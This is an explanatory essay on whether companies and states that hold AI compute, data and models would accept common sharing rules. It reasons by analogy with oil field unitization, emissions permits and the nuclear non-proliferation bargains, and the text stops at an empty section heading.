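# Would those who already hold AI computing power, data and models agree to share them under common rules?

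## Who holds AI resources, and when a holder gains by sharing them

A modern AI system, such as the model behind ChatGPT, learns from data and needs compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run it. The finished model is also a resource. It is a file of numbers, called weights, that anyone with enough compute can run. A few companies, nearly all of them in the United States and China, have most of the compute and most of the advanced models. A United Nations advisory body and researchers have proposed spreading these more widely, as have some of the companies, at least in their mission statements.

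Many proposals for sharing AI resources call for a shared allocation rule, which binds several parties and sets who may use or own a resource, or who receives the proceeds. The parties whose agreement counts most already have the resource and can go on using it without a rule. A holder, meaning a company or state that already controls a large share when the rule is proposed, will join only if it does at least as well inside the arrangement as outside it, unless a court or government can force it to join. Nuclear powers, satellite operators and oil well owners faced the same choice decades ago.

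### How concentrated the resources are

Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to the October 2026 estimate in *Geopolitics of AI*, a running tracker by the research institute Epoch AI that relies largely on customs records. The American share is rising, and reached 78% of the compute acquired in the first half of 2026, according to 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on the same data. China had 18% of the chips by number but only about 10% of the computing power because it relies heavily on weaker chips, partly due to US export controls.

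Other counts of China's share range from 5% to 15%, and they measure different things. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives China 15% and the United States 75% of the total performance in a dataset of AI supercomputers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives Chinese companies just over 5% at the end of 2025, because it leaves out smuggled chips and computing time that Chinese companies rent abroad. Smuggling could account for a fair part of the gap. Epoch AI's median estimate is that chips equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100s, a standard unit for such counts, were smuggled into China through 2025. That is about 3% of the world's stock, and the 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. The rest of the world has little on any of these counts. *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), from the bank MUFG, puts the European Union below 5%.

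Companies own most AI computing power. Their share of the supercomputer performance covered by *Trends in AI Supercomputers* rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, while the share held by governments and universities fell. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, and that Google had roughly a quarter. Chip supply is even more concentrated. Nvidia's chips account for over 60% of total compute, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip.

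OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading model developers, rent nearly all their compute from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented chips under the cloud companies that own them, so it doesn't show how much compute the developers use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the compute in operation at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half. These estimates are more tentative than the ownership figures, but if they are roughly right, a rule that only the top developers signed would not cover most of the chips in use.

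Spending will probably widen the lead. Goldman Sachs projected that the same five American companies would spend about $764 billion in 2026 on AI infrastructure and related investment, against about $102 billion for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance. This projection is taken second-hand from *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026), but the order of magnitude is plausible, since Epoch AI expected AI capital spending to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of gross world product.

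Advanced models are similarly concentrated. The United States and China account for nearly all the training compute used for the notable models in Epoch AI's database, according to a chart by the writer Dror Poleg. Data are harder to count, and a percentage of the world total would not mean much. Much training text comes from the open web, where any company can collect it. The concentrated part is the data firms keep to themselves, such as a search engine's record of what its users clicked on.

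### What a holder can take back

A chip can do only one job at a time, so an hour of computing given to one user is unavailable to others. Economists call such goods rival. This hardly matters when chips are plentiful, but CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, describes chip production as a binding constraint on the AI build-out in 2026, with factories years away from catching up. A holder that shares compute therefore immediately has less for its own use.

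A holder of compute can share it and still keep control of it. A cloud company that rents out chip time can cut the customer off the next day, though it does not have the same control over chips it has sold and shipped. This is one reason several proposals for agreements between states treat compute as the natural point of control.

Unlike computing power, data and model weights can be shared without the holder giving them up. Copying a dataset does not diminish it, as Garrido-Merchán (2026) points out in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, although hosting it, documenting it and keeping its licences in order all take work. A company that shares its weights still has them, but it permanently loses exclusivity because no court order can reliably recall every copy. That loss may be large, even though the company gives up almost nothing immediately.

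Model weights are of little use without the chips to run them, so a rule for sharing models but not computing power will mostly help parties that already have some computing power.

### What a rule can share

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) sorts the proposals by what would be shared. It covers sharing between countries, mostly from rich ones to poorer ones, but the same categories apply equally well to sharing between companies.

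Holders can share several development resources under common rules, namely compute, data, skilled people, and knowledge of how to train models. For compute, Dennis and colleagues suggest subsidies for cloud time or a common pool on the model of CERN, the particle-physics laboratory that several states fund together. They acknowledge that buying chips for other states will often run against the interests of the states that lead in AI. The existing public computing schemes, in the United States, Britain and the European Union, mainly serve rich countries.

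A holder can instead share access to finished systems while keeping the resources used to build them. It can offer this access through an application, an API (an interface by which outside software sends requests to a model on the company's own machines) or an open release of the weights. Lower prices in poorer countries and export finance would also count. A holder will care a great deal about whether it can later withdraw access, which it can do with an API but not with an open release.

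A rule can instead share financial proceeds, such as part of the profits or tax revenue, or equity in AI companies. Clare, Manning and Dennis, in a shorter essay under the same title, mention an "AI Growth Bond" that would buy such equity and pay out the dividends internationally. Money is the most flexible thing to receive, but it leaves the recipient as dependent on other people's technology as before, so countries that want their own AI industry tend to ask for resources. Clare and colleagues note that sharing resources raises the most serious security concerns and might slow progress at the frontier. They think sharing access is relatively tractable if someone guards against misuse.

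### The acceptance condition

A holder agrees to a rule if its expected payoff under the rule is at least its no-deal payoff, which is its expected payoff if the parties make no agreement. An expected payoff is the average of the possible payoffs, weighted by how likely each one is.

Suppose a holder has 60 of 100 units of value and everybody else has 40. A deal would raise the total to 130, perhaps because idle chips get used or because rivals stop paying for duplicate work. The holder needs 60 of the 130 to be no worse off, so it gains from any share above 46% (60 ÷ 130). If its share fell from 60% to 50%, it would still be richer, with 65 units. The others need at least 40 units, or 31%. Both sides therefore gain from any split that gives the holder between 46% and 69%.

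Deals can collapse, though. Say this one has a 20% chance of doing so, and that a collapse would leave the holder with 40, because by then it has given away things it cannot recover. Write *s* for its share of the 130:

0.8 × 130 × *s* + 0.2 × 40 ≥ 60

This works out at *s* ≥ 50%, four points more than the holder would want without the risk of collapse. The 40 it would keep after a collapse matters as much as the 20% chance of one. If the holder had only lent chip time and could take all of it back, a collapse would leave it with its original 60, and the threshold would return to 46% whatever the chance of collapse. If it had published its weights and a collapse left it with 20, it would want 54%. So a holder may sign an agreement about cloud access that could easily collapse, but refuse a more stable one about weights.

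The threat of compelled access, which is sharing ordered by a court, law or regulator, can lower the holder's payoff from refusing a deal. Suppose that refusing carries a 30% chance of compelled access, which would leave the holder with 30. Its no-deal payoff falls from 60 to 51 (0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 30), so it needs only a 39% share (51 ÷ 130) from a deal that is certain to hold. If the deal has a 20% risk of collapse, as before, it needs 41%. In this example, the threat lowers the share the holder needs by more than the risk of collapse raises it, even before any sharing is ordered.

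A no-deal payoff is a forecast, and fast-growing holders will forecast a high one. In September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the United States would have 80% of global computing power by 2028, according to IANS's *US to have 80 per cent of global computing power by 2028* (2026). A share of chips is not a share of value, so this figure cannot be used directly in the example. But expected growth still raises the share a holder will want. A holder that expects to go from 60 to 80 without a deal will want 62% of the 130.

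### Five challenges to sharing

Dennis and colleagues list five challenges that apply to every form of benefit sharing, and most of them could make this inequality false.

Sharing may be redundant because markets already spread AI widely. Clare and colleagues point to open models with hundreds of millions of downloads in more than 150 countries, and to falling API prices. If a deal would raise the total only from 100 to 102, the range of acceptable shares narrows to between 59% and 61%, which would hardly justify the negotiations. This objection is much stronger for access to finished systems than for compute, where the American share has been rising.

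Sharing AI resources may also be intractable, because companies resist giving up valuable resources or profits and states are reluctant to divert theirs. Holders will accept a deal only if it leaves them better off than having none. They already do well without one, and nobody has offered them enough to change that choice.

The third challenge is that sharing may increase risks, by putting dangerous capabilities in more hands or by intensifying a race in which developers cut corners on safety. Such harm would reduce the total. If the total fell from 130 to 110, the holder would need 55% of it.

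Geopolitical goals may then constrain sharing even where the sums look good. The simple condition assumes that a holder cares only about its own payoff, and rival states do not think like that. A holder that counted every unit its rival gained as a unit lost to itself would insist on at least half of the extra 30. That comes to 75 out of 130, or 58%. A deal is still possible on those terms, but a good part of the bargaining range has gone. (Towards friendly countries the same rivalry can work in favour of sharing, since a leading state may offer access in order to win partners and markets.)

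The last challenge is that holders may use sharing to coerce recipients. A country that builds its public services on another country's models may let its own industry decline. If that lowers its no-deal payoff from 40 to 25, it would have to accept 19% at the next renewal, when it could once have held out for 31%. Dennis and colleagues observe that a state with geopolitical motives may count this effect as a benefit.

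### Why bargains with joint gains fail

In the basic example, the parties would gain 30 extra units by agreeing on a split, yet parties in that position often fail to agree. The standard explanation comes from the study of war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon started from the fact that fighting destroys part of what the parties are fighting over, so some peaceful division would leave both better off than a war. He examined three possible reasons they fight anyway: private information, commitment problems and goods that are hard to divide. All three also apply to a holder of AI resources that refuses a sharing rule.

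Private information means that each side knows things about its own prospects that the other does not, and has reason to misstate them. Suppose the others think there is a 70% chance that the holder's no-deal payoff is 60 and a 30% chance that it is 80, and they can make one final offer. Offering 80 guarantees agreement and leaves them 50. Offering 60 leaves them 70 if the holder's payoff is 60, but only 20 if it is 80 and the holder refuses, for an average of 55. Since 55 is more than 50, they offer 60 and accept a 30% chance that the deal fails, even though both sides could have gained from one. The holder cannot fix this by announcing that its payoff is 80, because it would announce the same thing if it were 60. Bessent's forecast may likewise be an honest estimate or an opening bid, and outsiders cannot tell which. Audited figures on chips and spending would help, to the extent that holders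 let anyone see them.

Compute is easy to divide, since cloud companies already sell it by the hour, and money is easier still. But two rivals cannot each have half of being the first to build a given kind of system. Fearon himself doubted that indivisibility explains many wars, because the side that gets the prize can usually compensate the other. Robert Powell, another political scientist, went further in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). He argued that two parties who want the same indivisible prize could always draw lots, with odds that match their chances in a fight, and avoid the damage of fighting. The obstacle is that whoever loses the draw may break the promise to hand over the prize.

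A commitment problem arises when others don't rely on a party's promise because that party may gain by breaking it later. Fearon discussed one version in which a concession, such as giving up a strategic hill, changes who is stronger. Sharing a model's weights can have the same effect. Suppose the holder agrees to share its weights for 50% of the 130, which is above its minimum. Once the others have copies, the holder's fallback drops from 60 to 40, and they can offer it 31% instead. It would have to accept. A holder that foresees this refuses the 50%, and everyone loses the gain from sharing, even though nobody lied. The holder might still agree to share the weights in stages, or to keep the model on its own machines and sell access, because it would then have something left to withhold.

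Powell traced commitment problems to large, rapid shifts in power. A party that expects to become weaker soon cannot count on its partner to honour today's terms once the partner is stronger, so it may prefer to use its advantage while it lasts. Holdings of compute are shifting at about that speed. The world's stock roughly tripled in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, while OpenAI's grew about fourfold. If those rates continued, a developer growing as fast as OpenAI would go from 10% of the world's compute to nearly 18% in two years. An allocation fixed at the start would by then differ greatly from what each party could get by leaving.

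## Oil fields and pollution permits: private holders asked to share

Oil companies that pool a field have to fix their shares permanently, often while they still disagree about how much oil lies under each company's land. American companies usually failed to agree, even when pooling would have made the field worth far more. In the United States and Europe, governments later got power companies and factories to accept pollution limits by giving them most of the permits for free.

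### Why rival firms drill too many wells

In the United States, whoever owns the surface usually owns the minerals below it and leases the drilling rights to a company. One reservoir can lie under dozens of leases. Oil moves underground towards any well that lowers the pressure. Under the legal rule of capture, it belongs to whoever brings it up. A company that leaves oil in the ground may lose it to a neighbour, so every company drills more wells and pumps faster than it would if it had the field to itself.

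The extra wells waste money. Companies on the Hendrick field in west Texas drilled one well per 10 acres, at $57,000 each, although one per 80 acres would have drained the reservoir quickly, according to Libecap and Wiggins (1984), in *Contractual Responses to the Common Pool*. Fast pumping also wastes oil. Natural gas dissolved in the oil helps push it to the surface, but if the pressure drops too quickly, the gas escapes first, the remaining oil thickens, and some of it stays trapped permanently. Federal estimates from the 1920s put recovery at 20% to 25% of the oil under competitive drilling and 85% to 90% under controlled withdrawal. The higher figure is hard to believe, since a 1957 trade estimate put recovery at only 44% for fully pooled fields. The same estimate was 39% for partly pooled fields, and a difference of five percentage points is still a lot of oil on a large field.

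Unitization ends the race because the companies hand the field to one operator, usually the largest leaseholder, and each receives a fixed percentage of the net proceeds wherever the wells are. The operator can then plug redundant wells and use others to inject water or gas. If each company's share of the costs equals its share of the output, they all gain from whatever raises total profit. Units with matching shares have tended to last, and companies in them rarely threaten to pull out. At Prudhoe Bay in Alaska, where the companies had different shares in the oil and the gas, they kept fighting after signing the agreement.

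### Who managed to agree

By 1947 companies had fully unitized only 12 of about 3,000 American oil fields, running each as a single operation and sharing the proceeds. More often they tried prorationing, in which each company keeps its own wells but accepts a quota. This is easier to negotiate because nobody has to put a permanent value on each lease.

Libecap and Wiggins compared attempts at prorationing on the five largest oil fields found in Oklahoma and Texas between 1926 and 1935. They measured how concentrated each field was by its effective number of equal-sized firms, so a field with one giant firm and many tiny ones counts as having only a few.

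| Field | Effective number of firms | Private agreement | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yates | 1.9 | Within two months | Full |
| Oklahoma City | 5.0 | Within one month | Good at first, then weaker |
| Hendrick | 10.0 | None | Full only under state control |
| Seminole | 14.0 | None | Full only under state control |
| East Texas | 64.6 | None | Only under military occupation in 1931 and federal controls in 1933 |

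Five fields are a small sample, and concentrated fields may differ in other ways. Drilling costs do not seem to explain the pattern, since wells were cheap on both Yates and East Texas, which had opposite results. Oklahoma City is probably the best evidence, because the number of firms changed on a single field. As drilling spread into the city, dozens of small firms arrived on town lots, the private agreement broke down, and the large companies asked the state to intervene.

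On this measure, AI compute looks more like the Yates field than East Texas, because a few companies own most of it. But companies that agree among themselves to limit output risk prosecution under antitrust law. Because of this risk, the Yates companies asked Texas to enforce their agreement even though it was working.

Companies also disagreed about the basis of the quotas. Large ones preferred quotas by acreage, while small ones wanted quotas per well because they could then raise their share by drilling. In September 1931 the Texas regulator allowed each East Texas well 225 barrels a day. Companies drilled an average of 110 wells a week for the next year and a half, and by December 1932 the regulator had cut the quota to 37 barrels to limit total output. A congressional committee later reported that the quota rules had contributed to 23,000 unnecessary wells on the field, which at $26,000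 each cost about $600 million. Despite the concession on per-well quotas, small firms went on breaking the quotas and challenging them in court.

### Why owners of the best leases held out

Wiggins and Libecap (1985), in *Oil field unitization*, traced the failure of unit negotiations mainly to private information about what each lease was worth. A companion paper the same year, Libecap and Wiggins (1985), *The Influence of Private Contractual Failure on Regulation*, explains that a well gives information only about the rock around it, so each company knows its own part of the field best and its engineers have to guess what lies between the wells. On the Prentice field in west Texas, companies' estimates of porosity, the share of the rock made up of spaces that can hold oil, differed by 60% to 100%, and such disputes helped delay agreement for nine years. All seven Texas fields that Libecap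 and Wiggins studied in the files of one of the state's largest producers ended up only partly unitized.

Suppose two owners share a field. One believes it would get 0.7 of the field's present value without a deal, and the other believes it would get 0.5. These estimates add up to 1.2, so they cannot both be right, but each owner trusts its own engineers. If unitization raises the field's value by 15%, the first owner needs a share of at least 0.61 (0.7 ÷ 1.15) and the second needs at least 0.43. These shares add up to 1.04, so no deal is possible. If unitization raises the value by 30%, they need 0.54 and 0.38, or 0.92 in total, which leaves 8% of the enlarged field to bargain over. A deal requires a gain of at least 20%, the amount by which their claims exceed the field's present value.

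This disagreement shrinks as the wells produce and everyone sees the results, but so does the gain from unitizing. If the claims have fallen to a total of 1.05 by the time unitization would add only 10%, the owners can agree, because together they need only about 0.95 of the unitized total. By then they have drilled most of the unnecessary wells. Libecap and Wiggins found that private units typically formed late in a field's life.

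Negotiators base each owner's share on estimates that all parties can see. Owners sign gladly if their private data suggest their lease is worth less than the public estimate, but have a reason to wait if the data suggest it is worth more. Owners of the most productive leases were the most likely to stay out, because those leases would last longest and their value was therefore the most uncertain.

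Small owners also had less to lose by waiting. Suppose a field is worth 100 if the companies unitize it now and 90 if they delay. An owner with a 5% share that expects new data to raise its share to 6% gets 5.4 by waiting, against 5 now. An owner with a 50% share that expects to rise to 51% gets 45.9 by waiting, against 50 now. The others could try to buy out the small owner, but then every owner would claim to have a rich lease, and nobody could check. *Imperfect Information, Multilateral Bargaining, and Unitization*, a laboratory study modelled on oil field negotiations, linked imperfect information to the sharing rules that bargainers chose and to failed contracts.

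### Oklahoma, Texas and federal land

Governments responded to these failures in different ways. A 1945 law in Oklahoma let the state force every leaseholder on a field into a unit once 85% had agreed, and in 1951 the legislature lowered the threshold to 63%, weighted by acreage. Texas required unanimity. In Wyoming, where most of the land was federal, the federal government encouraged companies to unitize before they had found oil. Leases in a unit ran for as long as the unit did and did not count towards the limit on how much federal land one company could lease in a state.

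In 1948, fieldwide units produced 58% of Wyoming's oil, 9% of Oklahoma's and none of Texas's. By 1975 the figures were 82%, 38% and 20%. After adjusting for field size and how much oil had already been extracted, Libecap and Wiggins estimated that in 1975 the federal rules added 59 percentage points to Wyoming's share compared with Texas, and that Oklahoma's rules added 14 points to its share.

Some older federal fields offer a better test than the comparison of three states, which cannot rule out other differences between them. Companies had developed these fields before forming a unit. The acreage exemption still applied there, but negotiations dragged on and broke down much as they did in Texas. Drillers found Salt Creek, Wyoming's largest field, in 1917, but its owners did not unitize it until 1939. The federal incentives evidently worked much better when nobody yet knew who had the rich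 leases. Companies could then accept a simple split by acreage. As drilling proved parts of the field, only leases in those parts shared the proceeds, so the owner of a rich lease did not have to subsidize dry land.

Oklahoma's law helped even though it applied only to developed fields, where the disputes had already started. In a random sample of 261 Oklahoma units, 134 went ahead without unanimous consent. The threat of compulsion may have produced some of the unanimous votes too, because an owner that refused could no longer count on keeping its own wells. The law therefore lowered the payoff from having no deal in the acceptance condition. Opponents tried to repeal it in 1947, but the 1951 amendment passed with little dispute. By then the West Cement Medrano field was producing 70,000 barrels a day more than it would have without a unit.

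Smith and Libecap (2001) argue in *Regulatory Remedies to the Common Pool* that where a field contains both oil and gas, forcing the owners to run it as a single unit may unavoidably leave some of them worse off.

In Texas, companies that could not get every owner to sign formed smaller units around those who refused. They divided the Slaughter field into 28 parts and spent about $156 million on injection wells along the boundaries, just to stop oil moving from one part to another. Weaver (1986) reports that Texas achieved substantial unitization even though, by 1985, it was the only oil-producing state without a unitization statute. Partial units help explain how this fits with the 20% figure, which counts only units that cover a whole field. In 1971, the 15 largest partial units alone produced 26% of the state's oil.

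Texas never passed a compulsory law, largely because the small producers who resisted private units also fought the bills, according to Libecap and Wiggins. Texas had more of these producers than Oklahoma, and its drilling rules already favoured them. *Land Tenure Patterns and Unitization* calls this kind of explanation partly valid but incomplete, and points to differences in land ownership between the two states. Either way, an owner that can block a private deal may also be able to block the law meant to replace it. Large AI companies could probably do the same, since they have far more money for lobbying than a Texas driller had.

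It is too late to divide existing AI chips before anyone knows who has them. Profits from systems that haven't been built yet are more like an undrilled oil field, because nobody knows who will earn them. A rule for sharing those profits would be easier to agree on now than after one company has pulled ahead.

### Buying consent with free permits

The air was another shared resource, and companies had been polluting it without paying. Under a cap-and-trade system, the government limits total emissions and issues enough permits, usually called allowances, to match that limit. Companies must hand in one allowance for each ton they emit, and they can buy or sell allowances. The limit makes the allowances valuable, so the government has to decide who gets them.

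Under grandfathering, existing users receive rights in proportion to their past use or holdings. The US Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990 used a version of it for sulphur dioxide, the main cause of acid rain. The law aimed to cut annual emissions by 10 million tons from their 1980 level. Power companies could not expect to go on as before, since bills proposed in the 1980s would have forced many of them to install expensive equipment. Congress instead let them choose how to cut emissions and gave them nearly all the emission allowances for free.

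Most plants received allowances based on the fuel they had burned in 1985–1987, multiplied by a standard emission rate. A dirty plant therefore got fewer allowances than it needed, while a plant that had already cleaned up could have some to sell. Congress also gave extra allowances to plants in Illinois, Indiana and Ohio, states that burned a lot of high-sulphur coal and had powerful representatives.

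Enforcement was simpler than in an oil field. Monitors on the chimneys measured emissions continuously, and a company without enough allowances had to pay an automatic fine and make up the shortfall. Under the law, an allowance was not a property right, so Congress could take it back. The system cut emissions sharply. Court rulings and new regulations after 2008 made the allowances almost worthless by 2012, but the pollution limits remained in force.

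The European Union's emissions trading system for carbon dioxide began in 2005. Governments had to give away at least 95% of allowances in the first period (2005 to 2007) and at least 90% in the second (2008 to 2012). In the first period they issued more allowances than companies turned out to need, and by 2007 the price had fallen close to zero.

While the allowances still had a price, many power companies made windfall profits. A company that burns coal uses up allowances it could have sold, so even if it got them free, it will generate electricity only if the electricity price covers their value. Suppose a company emits 100 tons and gets 95 allowances free, allowances cost €20 each, and it can pass 80% of the cost of all 100 on to its customers. It collects an extra €1,600 and spends only €100 on the five allowances it lacks, so it ends up €1,500 ahead. If it had to buy all 100, it would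 pay €2,000 and lose €400, so governments could have left it no worse off with 20 free allowances, about a fifth of what they gave it. This example leaves out lost sales and the cost of cutting emissions.

This was less of a problem in the American system at first. Many US states set electricity prices according to what a company had spent, so a utility could not easily charge customers for allowances it had received free. European generators sold into more open markets, where this was easier.

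From 2013 the EU made power companies buy most of their allowances at auction, with exceptions mainly in poorer member states. Manufacturers still received many allowances for free because they compete with factories outside the EU. A 2023 reform is due to end free allowances for steel, cement and several other industries by 2034, while the EU phases in a charge on the carbon in competing imports. Free allowances were therefore a temporary concession for joining, at least for power companies, and governments raised more money from those companies once the system was established. A holder of AI resources who knows this history might ask for a guarantee that its free share will last.

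### Does grandfathering reward early grabbing?

Grandfathering gives the most to whoever used the most before the rule, which looks unfair to those who used little or came late. It may also encourage the behaviour that the rule is supposed to limit. A company that expects a future allocation based on past use has a reason to raise its use now. (Early investors in deep-sea mining later won similar protection.)

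The usual reply is that free allocation need not make the system less efficient. Suppose company A can cut a ton of emissions for €10 and company B for €30, and there is one allowance between them. If B gets it for free, B uses it and A makes the cut. If A gets it for free, A can sell it to B for, say, €20 and still make the cut. B would also end up with the allowance in an auction. The cut costs €10 in all three cases, and the only difference is who pays and who receives money for the allowance.

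Hahn and Stavins (2011), in *The Effect of Allowance Allocations on Cap-and-Trade System Performance*, call this the independence property. It means politicians can use the allowances to win support without weakening the limit or raising the cost of meeting it. *Economics and Politics in California*, an article from Resources, traces the result to a 1972 paper by the economist David Montgomery and says evidence has repeatedly supported it. Hahn and Stavins, however, found support for it in some cap-and-trade systems but not in others.

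The property depends on trade. *Why cap and trade should and does have appeal to politicians*, a short VoxEU article, points out that it fails if companies tend to keep whatever they receive. It also fails if regulators discourage them from selling. Both problems would probably be serious for compute. A developer may refuse to rent chips to a rival at any price, and US export controls already block many sales to China. An initial allocation between the two countries could then decide who uses the chips, as well as who gets paid.

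Free allocation also forgoes revenue that the government could have used to cut other taxes, so an auction may still be better for the economy as a whole. The independence property also doesn't cover what companies do before the rule arrives, which depends heavily on the baseline. Once the 1990 law had fixed 1985–1987 as its base years, a plant could not earn a larger allocation by burning more coal. In the East Texas field, however, a new well brought a new quota. A rule that shared out rights according to the chips each company had installed by some future date would similarly encourage companies to race to install more. A past date would avoid that, although companies might still expect the next rule to use a later one.

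### Can unequal users agree on shares?

Past use is only one possible basis for dividing a resource. Suppose two fishing boats can catch 24 and 8 tonnes, and their owners need to cut the total from 32 to 16. Equal shares would give each boat 8, so the smaller one would give up nothing. Proportional shares would give them 12 and 4. Cutting each boat's catch by 8 would leave the larger with 16 and the smaller with none. Even if both owners want to cut the total, either may prefer no agreement to a formula that gives them too little.

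*The role of communication in resolving commons dilemmas* (Hackett, Schlager and Walker, 1994) tested whether people can resolve this conflict through discussion. Participants in a laboratory chose how much to invest in a shared resource whose return fell as the group's total investment rose. Earlier experiments had shown that discussion helps identical users, who can agree on a total and divide it equally. In this study, participants received unequal endowments, at random in some sessions and through an auction in others, and the researchers varied how much they knew about one another. Discussion still brought the groups closer to the best joint result. Later experiments with unequal users have had mixed results.

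The auction sessions most closely resemble the position of AI companies, because a participant who has paid for a large endowment wants to recover the cost. *Heterogeneities, Information and Conflict Resolution* (Hackett, Dudley and Walker, 1994) directly examines past investments as an obstacle to agreement, along with differences in what users can produce.

These results are encouraging for a small group that can meet and talk, as the Yates companies did. But the experimenters had told participants how the resource would pay out, whereas the companies on the Prentice field argued for nine years, partly because they could not agree on what was in the rock.

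## Nuclear technology: the Baruch Plan and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

American oil companies that could not agree among themselves could turn to a state government, but governments have no higher authority to turn to, so an agreement between rival powers lasts only while each side prefers keeping it to breaking it. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up once an international authority controlled the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry everywhere. The Soviet Union refused. Two decades later both governments backed a more modest treaty, which let five states keep their weapons while the others promised never to build any. Nearly every country has joined it.

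### What the United States offered

The plan started with a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who had run a public power agency. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer led the consultants who drafted its report. They proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would own and control every dangerous step in producing nuclear material. According to Carnegie Endowment (2005), this meant all uranium mining, processing, conversion and enrichment, which can make uranium concentrated enough for a bomb.

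International ownership would have made cheating easier to spot, because any enrichment plant not run by the Authority would have been a violation, and inspectors would not have had to work out what it was for. The Authority would also have done its own weapons research, so that its staff would recognise new routes to a bomb, and it would have spread plants and stockpiles around the world. Governments and companies could still have done safer work, such as running research reactors, under licence.

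Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States on the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented the plan on 14 June 1946. The original report had relied on openness and cooperation instead of immediate punishment, as Los Alamos National Laboratory explains, but Baruch had added penalties. Under the UN Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto punishment, and Baruch wanted no veto to protect a country that broke the agreement. Delegates received the speech warmly, but many privately called the veto clause "unrealistic", according to Time's *International Faces to the Sun*.

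In the speech in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch said the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of the ones it had and share everything it knew with the Authority only when an "adequate" system of control was in effective operation. The United States could therefore have kept making bombs while the Authority surveyed Soviet uranium deposits. Baruch set no date for disarmament and no test of what counted as adequate. He also made the offer subject to American constitutional processes, which gave the Senate a chance to reject it.

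### Who goes first?

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, replied a few days later with the steps in the opposite order. A telegram from Walter Bedell Smith, the American ambassador in Moscow, quotes Gromyko's proposal for an agreement to ban the production and use of atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks, which only the United States had.

Each order left one side exposed to a commitment problem, because the other could take what it wanted and then break its promise. Suppose the American monopoly is worth 60 to the United States and leaves the Soviet Union with 40, while a world under working controls is worth 65 to each. If one side makes its concessions and the other backs out, the cheat gets 90 and the side that went first gets 20. (These numbers are invented.) Write *p* for the chance that the second side keeps its word. The side that goes first then expects:

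65*p* + 20(1 − *p*)

Going first gives the Soviet Union more than its no-deal payoff of 40 if *p* is above 44%. The United States has more to lose, so it needs *p* above 89%. Neither had much reason to be that confident, since whichever side went second would gain 25 by cheating. The Soviet threshold was also rising. If Stalin expected a bomb of his own to raise his no-deal payoff to 55, he needed *p* above 78%.

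A certain penalty of more than 25 would remove the temptation to cheat, which is why Baruch cared so much about the veto. But it is hard to see who would have imposed one on the United States. The Americans would have had the only bombs until the last stage, and they could count on a majority in any vote, a point that Nuremberg.media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021) makes from the Soviet side.

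The Americans also had reason to worry, because under Gromyko's sequence they would have destroyed their bombs before anyone could check what Soviet scientists were doing. Even Baruch's sequence would have narrowed their lead. Baruch thought another country would need several years to build a bomb from scratch, but only about 12 months if it seized one of the Authority's plants on its territory.

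On 30 December 1946 the Commission adopted a report that included Baruch's ban on the veto. The vote was ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to the newspaper account in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could still veto it. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, and the UN dissolved the Commission in 1952.

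### Was the offer sincere?

Historians disagree about whether the American government was sincere in proposing the Baruch Plan. The foreword to *The Baruch Plan*, a House Foreign Affairs Committee study from the early 1970s, describes the plan as an early and serious attempt at control. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, are more sceptical. They find that international control had broad support, but that some of this support was cynical and much of it was fragile. In their view, by mid-1946, about when Baruch gave his speech, the administration had given up whatever hope it once had for international control.

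These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different people. Oppenheimer's group probably wanted international control, while some officials who took over the plan saw it as an easy way to look cooperative. There is less evidence from Moscow. Soviet documents in the UMD Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily believe an agreement was possible or desirable.

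Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the Baruch Plan would have failed even without some of the causes of its failure. That seems right, because even a sincere American government could not have proved its good faith to Stalin without giving up its bombs first.

### The bargain of 1968

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that many more countries could have nuclear weapons within a decade. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to prevent this, and by the end of 1966 they had agreed that a treaty should ban the transfer of nuclear weapons to countries without them. Their proposal offered those countries very little in return for forgoing nuclear weapons. Several of them could probably have built a bomb within a few years, and they objected to a permanent division between states with nuclear weapons and states without.

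*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes how the superpowers rewrote the draft from the second half of 1967 to win these countries over. The UN General Assembly approved the result, the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in June 1968, and it came into force in 1970. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China could keep their weapons for the time being. In exchange, they would share civilian nuclear technology and pursue disarmament, with no deadline. All other members would give up the right to nuclear weapons and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their civilian facilities. The treaty does not require the five to accept the same inspections.

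Like the American sulphur dioxide law, the Non-Proliferation Treaty used a past cut-off date for grandfathering. Only states that had tested a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 counted as nuclear-weapon states. France and China both qualified but did not join until 1992.

The political scientist Dane Swango doubts that states agreed to give up nuclear weapons in exchange for civilian technology. He notes that the United States had not committed itself to helping states that did so, and that it shared technology with some countries outside the treaty. But he also reports that American allies and non-aligned states said they could not join such an unequal system without getting something in return, so they evidently wanted the promise of technology in writing.

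### How the promises have fared

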